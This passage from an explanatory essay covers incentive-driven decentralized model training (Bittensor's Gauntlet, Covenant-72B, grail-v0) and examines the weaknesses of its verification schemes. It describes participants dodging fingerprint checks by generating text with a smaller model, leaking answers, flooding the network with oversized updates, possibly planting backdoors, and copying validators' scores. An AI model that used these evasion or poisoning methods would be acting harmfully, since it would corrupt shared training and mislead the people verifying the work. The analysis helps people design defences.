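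According to Learn Bittensor, about 200 graphics processors took part in 84-second rounds. If each processor belonged to a separate client, the validator would have tested each client in full about once an hour. The quick checks can catch a machine that is switched off, but a client that replays the last global change on time could pass them until its next full test.

One Christmas Day, somebody disrupted the whole network by sending updates with enormous values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing it. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single oversized update can do damage before the sender's score drops, so their system rescales all updates to the same length. They also say that some malicious behaviour may go undetected. A backdoor is an obvious candidate, and the attacker would earn rewards while planting it.

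The same group later used Gauntlet for a much larger model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. On average, 24.4 clients submitted updates each round, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them. Some of the rest were spares kept to replace dropouts, while others failed the checks, for instance for suspected copying. *Covenant-72B* doesn't report how many were cheats.

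In the team's own evaluation, the model scored 67.1% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, says people would have been pleased to use the model in 2023 or 2024. So paid strangers can train a working model, but each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre processors, which limits who could join or create fake clients.

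Rewards also encourage people to look for weaknesses in the scoring. In a later project by the same team, participants earn money by generating text for reinforcement learning, and must attach a numerical fingerprint to show that they used the right model. Templar Research's *grail-v0* puts the chance of forging a full fingerprint by guessing at about one in 2¹⁴⁸. Some participants got around this check by generating the text with a smaller model, then running the correct one just to get the fingerprint. Others changed the first few words of a response to leak the answer.

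The validators now also check how likely the correct model would be to choose each word. This check sometimes flags honest participants, so Templar Research bans people only when a large share of their samples fail. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, a second-hand summary of a team broadcast, participants "broke" the first version of another reward competition within a day.

Validators also have a reason to free-ride, because testing is expensive. Some validators on Bittensor copied others' scores and received as much credit as those that did the testing.

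Gauntlet's main defence against copying would be hard to use in a hospital federation. Gauntlet trains on public text, so the validator can assign different parts to different clients and test each client's update on the part it was assigned. It also relies on all clients drawing from the same pool of text, which should make honest updates similar in size. Hospital records are not public, and hospitals do not draw them from a shared pool.
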